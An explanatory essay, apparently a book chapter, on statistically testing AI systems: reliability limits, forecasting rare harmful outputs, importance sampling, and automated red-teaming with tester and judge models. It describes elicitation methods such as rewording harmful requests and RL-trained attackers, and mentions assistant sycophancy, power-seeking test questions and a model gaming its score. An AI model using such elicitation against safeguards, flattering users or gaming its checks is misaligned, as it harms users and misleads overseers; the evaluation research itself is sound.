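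They also examined two ways around the problem. A reliability growth model extrapolates from how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

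The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli saw no good reason to assume independence. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Confirming independence at the required level by testing would take as long as the tests the three versions were supposed to replace.

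Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion in the same year. They use failure data from a command and control system to show why progress slows down. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose a little less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so programmers remove them first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time.

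A good track record gives only limited assurance. If a development method has succeeded in all n projects so far, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is about 92%. They concluded that no method existed for showing in advance that a system relying on complex software was ultra-reliable. In that case, society could accept a weaker requirement or choose not to use the system.

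Later authors sometimes cited Littlewood and Strigini as having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but they deny this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They say the limit depends on the system and on how much testing the team can do, and they thought faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. When such long tests are feasible, they add, doubts about the oracle and the test equipment become the main limit. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

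That applies to generative AI too. Few chat assistants control anything as dangerous as an aircraft, but a product with a billion uses a day needs a failure rate of one in a billion to average one failure a day. Three billion tests equal three days of its normal traffic, so its owner might be able to afford the computing. But people or software would then have to grade three billion replies with almost no mistakes.

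### Somani's case for formal methods

In *Why Testing AI for Safety Is Necessary* (2026), the technologist Neel Somani argues that running 10,000 test cases instead of 1,000 only looks like progress, because an AI system has infinitely many possible inputs and any suite covers a negligible fraction of them. Passing the suite doesn't rule out failures on inputs no one tried. Somani wants companies to invest in formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system has a specified property. As an example of ruling out failures by design, he cites the programming language Rust, which eliminated whole classes of memory errors that programmers previously had to test for.

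The rounding-error argument doesn't apply to random samples, because the rule of three doesn't depend on the size of the input space. Ten thousand messages drawn at random from the operational profile give the same bound whether customers could send a million different messages or 10^100, just as an opinion poll doesn't need more people in a larger country. Coverage of the input space matters for a claim about every input, such as the one Dijkstra wanted to make about his multiplication circuit, but not for a claim about how often customers get a bad reply.

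Somani's argument is stronger for rare but very damaging failures. If one bad reply could ruin the company, a bound of 3 in 10,000 is not very reassuring. The bound also doesn't protect against an attacker who searches for the one message that works.

Somani's main example doesn't support him as well as he thinks. Robodebt, an automated system for recovering welfare debts in Australia, produced false debt notices by averaging people's income over time. The flaw was in the rule, so a proof that the software followed the rule would have succeeded. Somani says that formal methods force people to spell out what they care about, and doing so might have exposed the bad assumption, but testing could have exposed it too. If false notices were common, comparing a few hundred randomly chosen notices with people's real earnings would have been enough.

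Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, which may not match reality. For free text, nobody knows how to write most of that description. "The output is a whole number of grams" is easy to define formally, but "the reply does not mislead the customer" is not. Dobriban (2025) reports in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* that developers can make a model's output meet basic formatting rules but can't ensure that it is logically correct. So far, researchers can rigorously analyse only individual components of generative AI systems.

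Sceptics also point out that engineers rarely manage such proofs outside AI. Today's drones come without a proof that they can't crash or cause harm, according to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Such a proof would be worth a lot of money, so someone would probably have produced one if it were remotely practical. In a comment on that post, a defender of formal methods replied that engineers should design systems whose safety they can verify, and that AI may soon be good enough at mathematics to help. That could work for new systems, but it doesn't provide a way to verify the chat assistants that companies use now.

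Somani concedes that the tools are immature, that few people know how to use them, and that they can't prove a system will never do anything bad. The postal company could still use them for part of its product. If ordinary code inserts every price from the postage calculator, a programmer may be able to prove that every quoted price matches the calculator's. The company still has to sample responses to find out whether the sentences around the price mislead customers.

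### When a few hundred tests are enough

Many decisions don't depend on rare failures. A suite of 59 independent tests has a 95% chance of revealing a problem that affects one use in 20, and 299 tests give the same chance of revealing one that affects one use in 100. Tests on this scale will usually find plenty to fix in an early prototype.

Modest numbers of tests also work for comparing two versions, particularly if both answer the same questions. Suppose the old assistant fails 100 of 1,000 questions and the new one fails 124. If they answered separate sets of questions, the difference of 2.4 percentage points would have a standard error of 1.4 points, and chance could easily explain it. But suppose they answered the same questions and had the same result on 940. Of the remaining 60, the new version failed 42 and the old one 18. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that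 uneven would occur only about three times in a thousand. Comparing question by question removes the noise from the 940 questions with matching results, which do not help to decide which version is better.

Dobriban describes another use for a modest sample. Suppose the assistant's software gives every reply a risk score, and the company wants to pass conversations with high scores to its staff, but for no more than 1% of messages. It scores 999 randomly chosen messages and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. The next message's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold. This limits how often staff have to step in, but not how often the assistant is wrong.

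*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes two meanings of a score. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is less certain because the benchmark is only a sample of that population, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly beyond it. The report recommends that evaluators state which accuracy they are measuring, calculate the uncertainty for that measure, and disclose their statistical assumptions.

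It also recommends a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each system. Keller and colleagues tried this on results from 22 language models. A group of them averaged about 83% on two tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, the models were fairly consistent when given the same question repeatedly, but their scores varied more from question to question. On the logic task, the reverse was true. A tester with a limited budget should therefore write more questions for the table task and run the same questions more times for the logic task.

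The number of questions to use depends on the purpose. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States and the European Union. The network advises evaluators to weigh the cost of more questions against statistical power, the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. It also advises them to state what they want to measure before they begin, check automatic grading against human judgements on a representative sample, and document every change to the procedure.

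NIST is working on its own voluntary practices. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it invited comments on a draft until 31 March 2026. Analysing and reporting results is the last of the draft's three stages, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

### When every test is expensive

Some tests take so long that even a few hundred are hard to get. The evaluation organisation METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. In May 2026 its interval for the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Even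 if an agent passed all five of the longest tasks, the full formula would allow a failure rate of up to 45% on tasks of that kind. METR would learn more about those five tasks by running each one a hundred times, but not much about others.

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is designed to get more information from each test by choosing it carefully. If earlier models nearly always got two questions both right or both wrong, a tester who has run a new model on one of them would learn little from running it on the other. ProEval uses other models' scores to predict the new model's result on every question in a benchmark and to calculate which results tend to go together. It runs the question that would most reduce the uncertainty about the overall average, updates all its predictions and then chooses the next question.

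With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model under test, the researchers report that other methods needed 8 to 65 times as many samples to get within one percentage point of the true average on four benchmarks. ProEval often needed only one or two. With so few samples, most of the information must come from the other models. A separate comparison, in which each method could test 1% of a benchmark's questions, gives an idea of how much. These are the average errors in percentage points:

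| Benchmark | Random questions, no other models | Random questions, with other models' scores | Chosen questions, with other models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| MMLU (law questions) | 6.3 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 6.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| ToxicChat (safety) | 6.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

On StrategyQA and ToxicChat, nearly all the improvement came from the other models' scores, and random questions did about as well as chosen ones. On the law questions, most of the improvement came from choosing which ones to use.

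The baselines were not very demanding. Besides random sampling, they included four older methods that also choose questions adaptively, but all four had larger errors than random sampling on the law questions. Huang and colleagues mention methods that cut a benchmark down to a small fixed subset as related work, but leave them out of the main comparison. They also counted how many samples it took to get within one point of an average they already knew. Someone testing a new model doesn't know the average and has to rely on the method's own estimate of its uncertainty.

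That trust can be misplaced if the new model behaves differently from the old ones. In one test, a poor choice of comparison models increased the error by up to 100 times. ProEval selects similar models and gives no estimate if it finds fewer than three. For a new benchmark with no earlier results, it has to rely on similarities in the wording of the questions. In that setting, one version beat random sampling on six of nine datasets.

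These savings could be considerable for a team that reruns the same benchmark after every small change to a model. They don't help with rare failures, because an error of one percentage point is a hundred times as large as a failure rate of one in 10,000.

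## Can rare failures be forecast without billions of tests?

A pass does not show how close a system came to failing. Suppose the postal company sends its assistant two messages, once each, and gets acceptable replies to both. If it repeated them enough times, it would find that the first leads to a promise of free postage about once in 100 replies and the second about once in a billion. Both messages passed the original test, but their elicitation probabilities, 0.01 and 0.000000001, show that the first is a much greater risk.

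Small elicitation probabilities also add up. If each of 100,000 messages has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting the promise, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, although no single message looks dangerous.

A tester can estimate an elicitation probability by running the same prompt many times and counting the failures, but measuring a probability of one in a million this way takes millions of runs. Testers who can see the model's token probabilities can instead multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in a particular reply, which gives the probability of exactly that reply without sampling. But this method covers only one wording at a time. "Your postage is free" and "You won't have to pay for postage" have separate probabilities, and nobody can list every sentence that makes the same promise.

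### A line through the ten riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the elicitation probabilities of a small set of queries to forecast the highest one in a much larger set. They begin by converting each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p).

A higher score means a higher risk. The score can be any number, positive or negative, and every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so extending a trend in the scores never gives an impossible probability.

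The researchers keep the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. For each, they estimate what share of all queries would score higher, which is roughly 1 in 1,000 for the top query in a set of 1,000. They then fit a straight line to the ten points:

ln(share of queries above the score) = a × score + b.

The forecast for the highest score among n queries is −(ln n + b)/a, found by setting the share to 1/n and solving for the score.

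Suppose the postal company calculates the probability of a free-postage promise for 1,000 customer messages. The tenth-highest is one in a million, which marks the top 1% of messages, and the highest is one in 10,000, which marks the top 0.1%. A line through these two points is enough to show the arithmetic. Between them, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so it shrinks by a factor of 2/3. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold step:

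| Messages | −ln p | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| Top 0.1% (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 0.01% (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| Top 0.001% (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| Top 0.0001% (forecast) | 2.7 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

Among 100,000 messages, the company should expect the riskiest to have about a 1.7% chance of eliciting the promise. If it had run each of the 1,000 messages once, all would almost certainly have passed, and the rule of three would have put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 in 1,000. Adding up the probabilities along the line gives a failure rate of about 1.3 in a million. About nine-tenths of those failures would come from the riskiest 0.1% of messages, and a sample of 1,000 contains only about one such message.

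The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel type, the logarithm of the share of values above a threshold falls almost linearly once the threshold is high enough. Jones and colleagues chose this type partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. The line is therefore a plausible guess, which they tested on data.

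### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test used questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out harmful information, and the researchers calculated the probability that the model being tested would answer with one specific harmful sentence. They tested four models from Anthropic's Claude family, including two base models, which had not been trained to act as assistants. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest of these probabilities in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, which stood in for deployment.

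The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. If that percentage and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute error was still below 0.02 because most of the probabilities were so small.

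Underestimates are the more dangerous errors, because a developer who relies on one may release an unsafe model. The line underestimated in 34% of its forecasts and the baseline in 72%. The line's average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline hardly improved. The paper's introduction reports a better success rate, with 86% of forecasts within a factor of ten, but only for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

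The same line can forecast what share of queries will have an elicitation probability above a threshold such as 0.5. For thresholds that few or no queries in the evaluation set had crossed, the forecasts were off by an average of 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the baseline.

The probability of one fixed sentence is a crude measure of danger, so the researchers also ran a smaller test with sampled responses. They collected at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted how many contained a keyword that the harmful instructions would need. In 75% of the cases where the highest elicitation probability was below 0.5 in the evaluation set but above 0.5 in deployment, the forecast was also above 0.5. This test is more realistic, but it took at least a million responses for deployments of no more than 10,000 queries.

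Another experiment used the forecasts to plan red-teaming. A red team with a fixed budget can buy many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Choosing by forecast gave the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

These deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as their evaluation sets. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries too, but they lacked the resources to test this. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line across six orders of magnitude, twice as many as in their longest tests.

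### When the worst inputs are missing from the sample

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on prompts that real people had sent to chatbots, using those marked as toxic in the public collection WildChat. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast based on 250 prompts underestimated the highest score among 2,050 others by a factor of about 60.

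They trace such errors to several causes. One is chance, because ten points never determine a line exactly. With the usual way of placing the points, chance makes the forecast too high on average, which may be why only a third of the original forecasts were underestimates. Another is curvature. If the scores of rarer and rarer queries rise faster than the line, the forecast will be too low.

The hardest problem is a rare kind of input that the sample doesn't contain. Suppose one postal customer in 100,000 pastes in a chain email with a fake voucher, and the assistant then promises free postage half the time. A sample of 1,000 messages has a 1% chance of including such an email, while a million messages will include about ten. The company's line could fit the ordinary messages perfectly and still miss the problem, because those messages may contain no information about how the assistant handles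 chain emails.

This may explain why the two studies reached such different results. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about a substance from one set of instructions, so the queries were probably more alike than real prompts are.

Both studies drew their evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, but in practice the two sets can differ. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be nearly identical by standard statistical measures and still be arbitrarily far apart at the extreme end. A company that finds its January and December messages almost indistinguishable on average therefore can't assume that the worst message will be equally bad in both months.

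Schwarzer and Niekum make forecasts more accurate by changing the model rather than the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a pool of inputs into a small and a large set, forecast the worst scores in the large set from the small one, and train the model to reduce the error. In two artificial settings, a password-guarding chatbot and an agent that had to avoid traps on a grid, the squared error fell by factors of 60 and 14. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the error by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. They trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also warn that a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its reply if the score covers only the first word. They checked thousands of longer replies from trained models and found no leaks.

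### Ten thousand answers to the same question

A forecast is only as good as the elicitation probabilities behind it, and many of these are too small to show up in a few responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models with downloadable weights. One request asked for a deceptive email that would trick people into revealing their banking details. None of the requests used a jailbreak, a wording designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers first took a single response to each request, always choosing the most probable token. They then sampled 10,000 responses at a temperature of 1 and had a judge model grade them. These are the shares of requests that led to at least one harmful response:

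| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The larger sample shows that Llama-3.1-8B can produce a harmful answer to about three-quarters of the requests, although both it and Olmo-3-7B look safe when judged on one response to each. The requests were undisguised and identical each time, so a user could get a harmful answer by asking often enough.

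But the right-hand column depends heavily on the judge, because one mistake in 10,000 gradings is enough to count a request as a failure. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would, on average, count nearly two-thirds of the requests as failures even if the model never misbehaved. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge made fewer such errors, at least on that model's responses. If its errors were spread evenly over the requests, it wrongly flagged at most about 2 responses in 100,000.

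### Sampling from a riskier model

Few teams can afford 10,000 responses to every query. Importance sampling, an established statistical method for rare events, needs fewer. The tester samples from a second model, called the proposal model, that is more prone to the behaviour, and then corrects for having used the wrong model. Each harmful response counts in proportion to how likely the target was to give it, compared with the proposal model. For k sampled responses, the estimate is

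(1/k) × the sum, over the harmful responses, of P_target(response) / P_proposal(response).

Suppose the target gives a particular harmful reply once in 10,000 times and the proposal model gives it once in ten. The tester would most likely not see that reply in 500 responses from the target, but would see it about 50 times in 500 from the proposal model. Each of those 50 replies has a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001, which is the target's true rate.

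Real models can give many different harmful replies, each with its own weight. The estimate is right on average if the proposal model can produce every harmful reply that the target can. But if the proposal model very rarely gives a harmful reply that the target gives more often, most samples will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low.

Wu and Hilton had earlier applied the method to inputs in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They fed random strings, such as sequences of English words or Python code tokens, to three very small models to learn how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find them, Wu and Hilton ran 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs through each model for each type of string. The methods under test could use only 65,536 model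 calls.

Importance sampling, which searched for inputs likely to produce the token, gave the best estimates. The alternative was to record the model's internal values on random inputs, fit a distribution to them and extend it into the tail. Wu and Hilton still see promise in this approach because it doesn't have to find an actual failure. They compare the problem to a cryptographic hash function, for which nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, although the probability of that output is easy to calculate. Their experiments covered only single tokens, chosen by the model without randomness, but the behaviour that worries developers usually involves long replies or a series of actions.

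In a follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that importance sampling over inputs often finds no example of the rarest tokens and so estimates their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted these zeros with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not know in practice.

Parulekar and Liu instead break a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance of following the last have a combined probability of one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat the best alternative on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, one of Wu and Hilton's methods could do better because it tended to overestimate, a bias that someone checking for catastrophic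 failures may prefer.

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to whole responses. Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The researchers also measured how often two models flattered the user or invented facts in response to harmless but leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest for the rarest behaviour.

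Ordinary sampling can also check these estimates only to a limited extent, because 10,000 samples quite often miss a response with a probability of one in 10,000. The researchers left requests that produced no harmful response out of the comparison. Some of their estimates are far smaller than one in 10,000, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, and may be right, but the comparison can't confirm them.

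*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) develops related methods for finding rare outputs and estimating their probability. Its experiments measure the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories, so they don't show how well the methods would work for harmful behaviour.

### The effect of rewording

An accurate probability for one query may be a poor guide to the probability for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The changes often shifted the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1.3 in 10 million chance of responding harmfully. With the most harmful rewording, the estimate was 28%.

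Picking the worst of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect, because some will be too high by chance. The researchers therefore sampled 100 ordinary responses to each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the worst rewordings, so most of the effect was real. Some rewordings also changed the request a little. In one, a user who wanted a refund no longer admitted to tricking the shop, which made the request sound more innocent.

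Angell and colleagues then tested whether estimates for some queries could predict the risk from others. Let F be the share of evaluation queries whose elicitation probability is at or below some threshold. If new queries come from the same distribution, the chance that at least one of n exceeds the threshold is

1 − F^n.

For example, if 99.9% of evaluation queries are at or below a threshold of 0.1, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the next 100 queries will exceed it. The researchers used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings as an evaluation set to predict the risk from the remaining 70%. The predictions were close at several thresholds.

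This was a fairly easy test. They split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request must have had versions in both sets, and the "unseen" queries were only new wordings of familiar requests. The formula also relies entirely on the evaluation set, so if no query in that set exceeded the threshold, F is 1 and the predicted risk is zero, however many queries are still to come. Forecasting rarer failures requires an extrapolation such as the straight line, and Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in it instead of the probability of one fixed sentence.

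### Who can use these methods

The postal company would struggle to use either method if it rented its model from a large developer. The quick version of the straight-line forecast needs token probabilities, which a provider may not share, and the importance-sampling method needs access to the model's weights. The company could still sample repeatedly, but 100 responses to a message are too few to distinguish a probability of one in 10,000 from one in a billion.

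*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes RARETRAP, a tool for testers without access to a model's internals. It estimates how likely prompts are to cause a given behaviour and describes the regions where the worst prompts lie. The tool requires an explicit probability distribution over prompts, and its estimate applies to that distribution, which may differ from what customers write.

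Deliberate attackers are a problem for all of these forecasts. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers draw their queries from a fixed distribution and don't learn from their failures, but acknowledge that real attackers may adapt. In the worked example, the riskiest of the 1,000 customer messages had a one in 10,000 chance of getting free postage. An attacker who sent only that message would have a 95% chance of success within 30,000 attempts. One who also tried new wordings might need far fewer.

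## How does one model write and run tests for another?

Jones and colleagues had a language model write the queries for their main test. Models can also converse with the target, which is the model being tested, and grade its responses. In a fully automated test, a tester writes the inputs or plays the user, the target responds, and a judge grades the responses. People still decide what to look for and check some of the results.

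### From a description to a score

Suppose the postal company worries that its assistant gives in too easily when customers are wrong. Sending 600 g inland costs €4. If a customer insists that it costs €2, the assistant should politely repeat the correct price. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

An employee starts by describing the behaviour: "The assistant accepts a customer's false claim about a price, or praises the customer for it." She adds the price list, so that the testing model can identify false claims, and perhaps an example conversation.

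The tester turns the description into scenarios. In one, a retired shopkeeper who has posted parcels for thirty years is sure he knows the prices. In another, a student in a hurry has misread the table. The tester then plays the customer. As the shopkeeper, it asks for the price, is told €4, and objects that it has always been €2. Because the tester reads each reply before writing its next message, it can respond to replies that a fixed script would not cover. Suppose the assistant apologises, thanks the shopkeeper for the correction and confirms €2.

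The judge receives the conversation, the description and a scale from 1 (no sign of the behaviour) to 10 (a clear and serious case). It gives this conversation a 9 and cites the apology as evidence. If the company counts scores of 7 or more as failures, and 12 of 100 conversations score that high, it reports a failure rate of 12%. Employees then read a sample of the conversations. The sample should include some with low scores, because employees who read only the flagged conversations would find the judge's false alarms but not the failures it missed.

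As with red-teaming, the 12% isn't the assistant's failure rate, because the tester invented the customers.

### Half a million questions for one chatbot

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (February 2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used this three-part design. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The tester was also Gopher, with different instructions. The judge was a classifier, a smaller model they had trained on conversations in which paid people tried to provoke chatbots, so that it could recognise offensive replies.

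Researchers had Gopher continue a text that began "List of questions to ask someone", and sampled until they had half a million different questions. Only about 2% of the questions were themselves offensive. According to the classifier, the chatbot gave an offensive reply to 3.7% of all the questions, or 18,444.

The researchers then tried three ways of finding failures more often. In one, they showed the tester five of its earlier questions, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies, and had it write more. In another, they trained the tester further on the questions that had drawn such replies. Both methods increased the share of offensive replies, but the extra training made the questions less varied.

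The third method was reinforcement learning. The tester wrote a question, the chatbot replied, and the tester received a higher reward the more likely the classifier rated the reply to be offensive. Training then made highly rewarded questions more likely. The most aggressive version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot gave offensive replies when asked what it would do if it were invisible, so training led the tester to repeat that question.

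This collapse happens because the thousandth question about invisibility gets the same reward as the first, so the reward doesn't push the tester toward new subjects. Perez and colleagues had added a penalty for straying too far from the tester's original distribution of questions. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied, and about as hard for the chatbot, as those the paid people had written.

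People and models also found different problems. About 36% of the human-written questions were offensive, compared with at most 19% of those generated with reinforcement learning. Of the 100 phrases most closely linked to offensive replies, 37 never appeared in the human-made dataset. Some findings also suggested fixes. One offensive joke that the chatbot often told appeared 546 times in its training data, so developers could remove it before training the next model.

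The same tester covered other subjects after a small change to its instructions. When it wrote 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, 3,206 of the replies contained one. Some were real helpline numbers, which the chatbot gave out in the wrong context or as its own. A simple pattern-matching program could find the numbers, so this test didn't depend on a classifier.

The tester was worse at listing groups of people whom the chatbot might treat unfairly. Its suggestions included "people who like brunch" and gnomes. Perez and colleagues recommended using such lists only to find candidates for human review.

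The tester and the chatbot also held conversations of up to 16 turns, 4,000 for each method. Whenever the tester was trying to provoke the chatbot, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on.

### Multiple-choice questions

Later in 2022, Perez and a team at Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, in which models wrote test questions for whole categories of behaviour. One of the datasets has 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as the inclination to seek power. A typical question asks the model whether it will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without human help. Only one of the two answers shows the behaviour. People wrote about a third of the questions, and models wrote the rest, which crowdworkers spot-checked.

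*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a 2024 post from a research training programme, compared the human-written and model-written questions in the mixture by putting both to GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. If both kinds measured the same tendency, a model should choose the suspicious answer about equally often in each. On average, the rates differed by 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Haiku. On the power-seeking questions, Haiku chose the suspicious answer 25% of the time when people had written the question and 88% of the time when a model had. Two developers who each had only one of the sets could have drawn opposite conclusions about the same model.

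Neither set was clearly better. The researchers found missing questions, missing answers, wrong answer keys and answers that hinted at the right choice. They also had GPT-4o mini rate every question from 1 to 10 for relevance and clarity. The model-written questions averaged 8.1, the human-written ones 7.2, and the examples that Anthropic's researchers wrote to guide the models 7.5. A well-written set of questions can therefore still lead to different conclusions about a model than another set does.

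The researchers then used a more capable model to write new questions in batches of 40, varying the instructions with 15 additions, such as a request for a historical setting or a moral dilemma. The gap between the new questions and the human-written ones shrank to two or three points only when they told the model which topics people had written about, so differences in topic probably caused much of the original disagreement. They left the topics out of the final version because people had missed some topics too. GPT-4o mini rated the new questions no better than the old model-written ones, giving both an average of 8.1. The average rose to 8.5 only because the researchers discarded every question rated below 7.

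Another of their checks tests the questions instead of the target. They asked a model to answer each question as badly as possible and then as well as possible, according to the definition of the behaviour. If the answer doesn't change, the question can't distinguish a good model from a bad one. Many of the questions that failed this check also confused the researchers, had the wrong answer marked, or were so extreme that the model refused to answer. The new questions did better than the old ones in most categories.

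All these questions ask a model what it would do or prefer, but it may behave differently when given a task. To find out, a tester has to set up a situation and observe what the model does.

### Templates at Microsoft

*A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built at Microsoft that gives the testing model less freedom. Experts write a template for a simulated user, with blanks for names and topics. In one example, a user called John tells a search assistant that he has read about the Champions League schedule and asks for more information. GPT-4 plays John and then grades the conversation using the experts' guidelines. The result is a defect rate, the share of conversations that meet the experts' definition of a failure.

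To check the grading, the team had people and GPT-4 score 266 answers from 1 to 5 for how well they kept to a set of source documents. The human and GPT-4 scores were identical for 60% of the answers and within one point of each other for 80.5%. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two graders picking scores at random would come within one point of each other 52% of the time. The team had not yet measured how often two people would agree, so it is hard to say how good 60% is.

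Magooda and colleagues treat a defect rate as a way to compare systems on the same tests. To them, a rate of 0% means only that a system didn't appear to fail any of the current tests. Of the three models they compared, one had a defect rate of 45.8% for reproducing copyrighted songs and the other two had 17.9%. Those two also had identical rates for books and for news. The team took these matches as a hint that the tests might be too coarse to tell the two models apart.

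Microsoft later offered its customers a similar tool, Azure AI Studio safety evaluations. It simulates a user trying to get unsuitable material out of a chatbot, then rates the replies. Sarah Bird, Microsoft's chief product officer for responsible AI, says in Ray's *Measurement is the key to helping keep AI on track* (2024) that groups of experts regularly audit the testing for accuracy and agreement with human ratings. She adds that getting the system to behave like the experts takes a lot of work. The article gives no results from these audits, so readers can't tell how much the tool's ratings still differ from human ones.

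According to the same article, before any model writes a test, Hanna Wallach's team at Microsoft Research must work out what a vague term such as "demeaning" should mean in practice. The team uses ideas from linguistics and the social sciences for this step, which Wallach calls systematization. To define fair treatment of people with disabilities, they worked with Microsoft's accessibility staff and talked to community leaders about their experience with AI. They needed that definition before they could write guidelines for scoring replies.

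### Petri

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool for exploring how a model behaves in many situations. For each situation, a researcher writes a paragraph called a seed instruction. The tester model, which Anthropic calls the auditor, then writes the target model's instructions and the user's messages. If the target is an agent, the tester also makes up the files the target reads and the results of its tool calls. The tester can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. This makes Petri good at discovering what a target might do, but less suited to measuring how often the target does it.

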